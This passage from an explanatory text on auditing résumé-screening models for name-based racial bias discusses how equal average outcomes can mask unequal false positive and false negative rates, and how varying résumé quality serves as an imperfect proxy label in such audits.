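| All applicants | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 24% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 24% |

The mean difference and the residual difference are both zero, but both error rates are higher for Black names. This could happen if the model gave less weight to qualifications when an applicant had a Black name. Because of their names, good applicants would lose interviews and weaker ones would gain them.

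Experimenters can partly test for this by writing résumés of different quality. Roy and colleagues, for instance, compared American names on résumés with every required qualification and on versions with three removed. Whether a résumé meets the requirements then substitutes for the missing label, though imperfectly, because a stronger résumé does not guarantee better work. Experts also did not always agree with the researchers about which résumé was stronger. When 15 of them compared edited résumés with the originals, about 80% of their judgments matched the researchers'.
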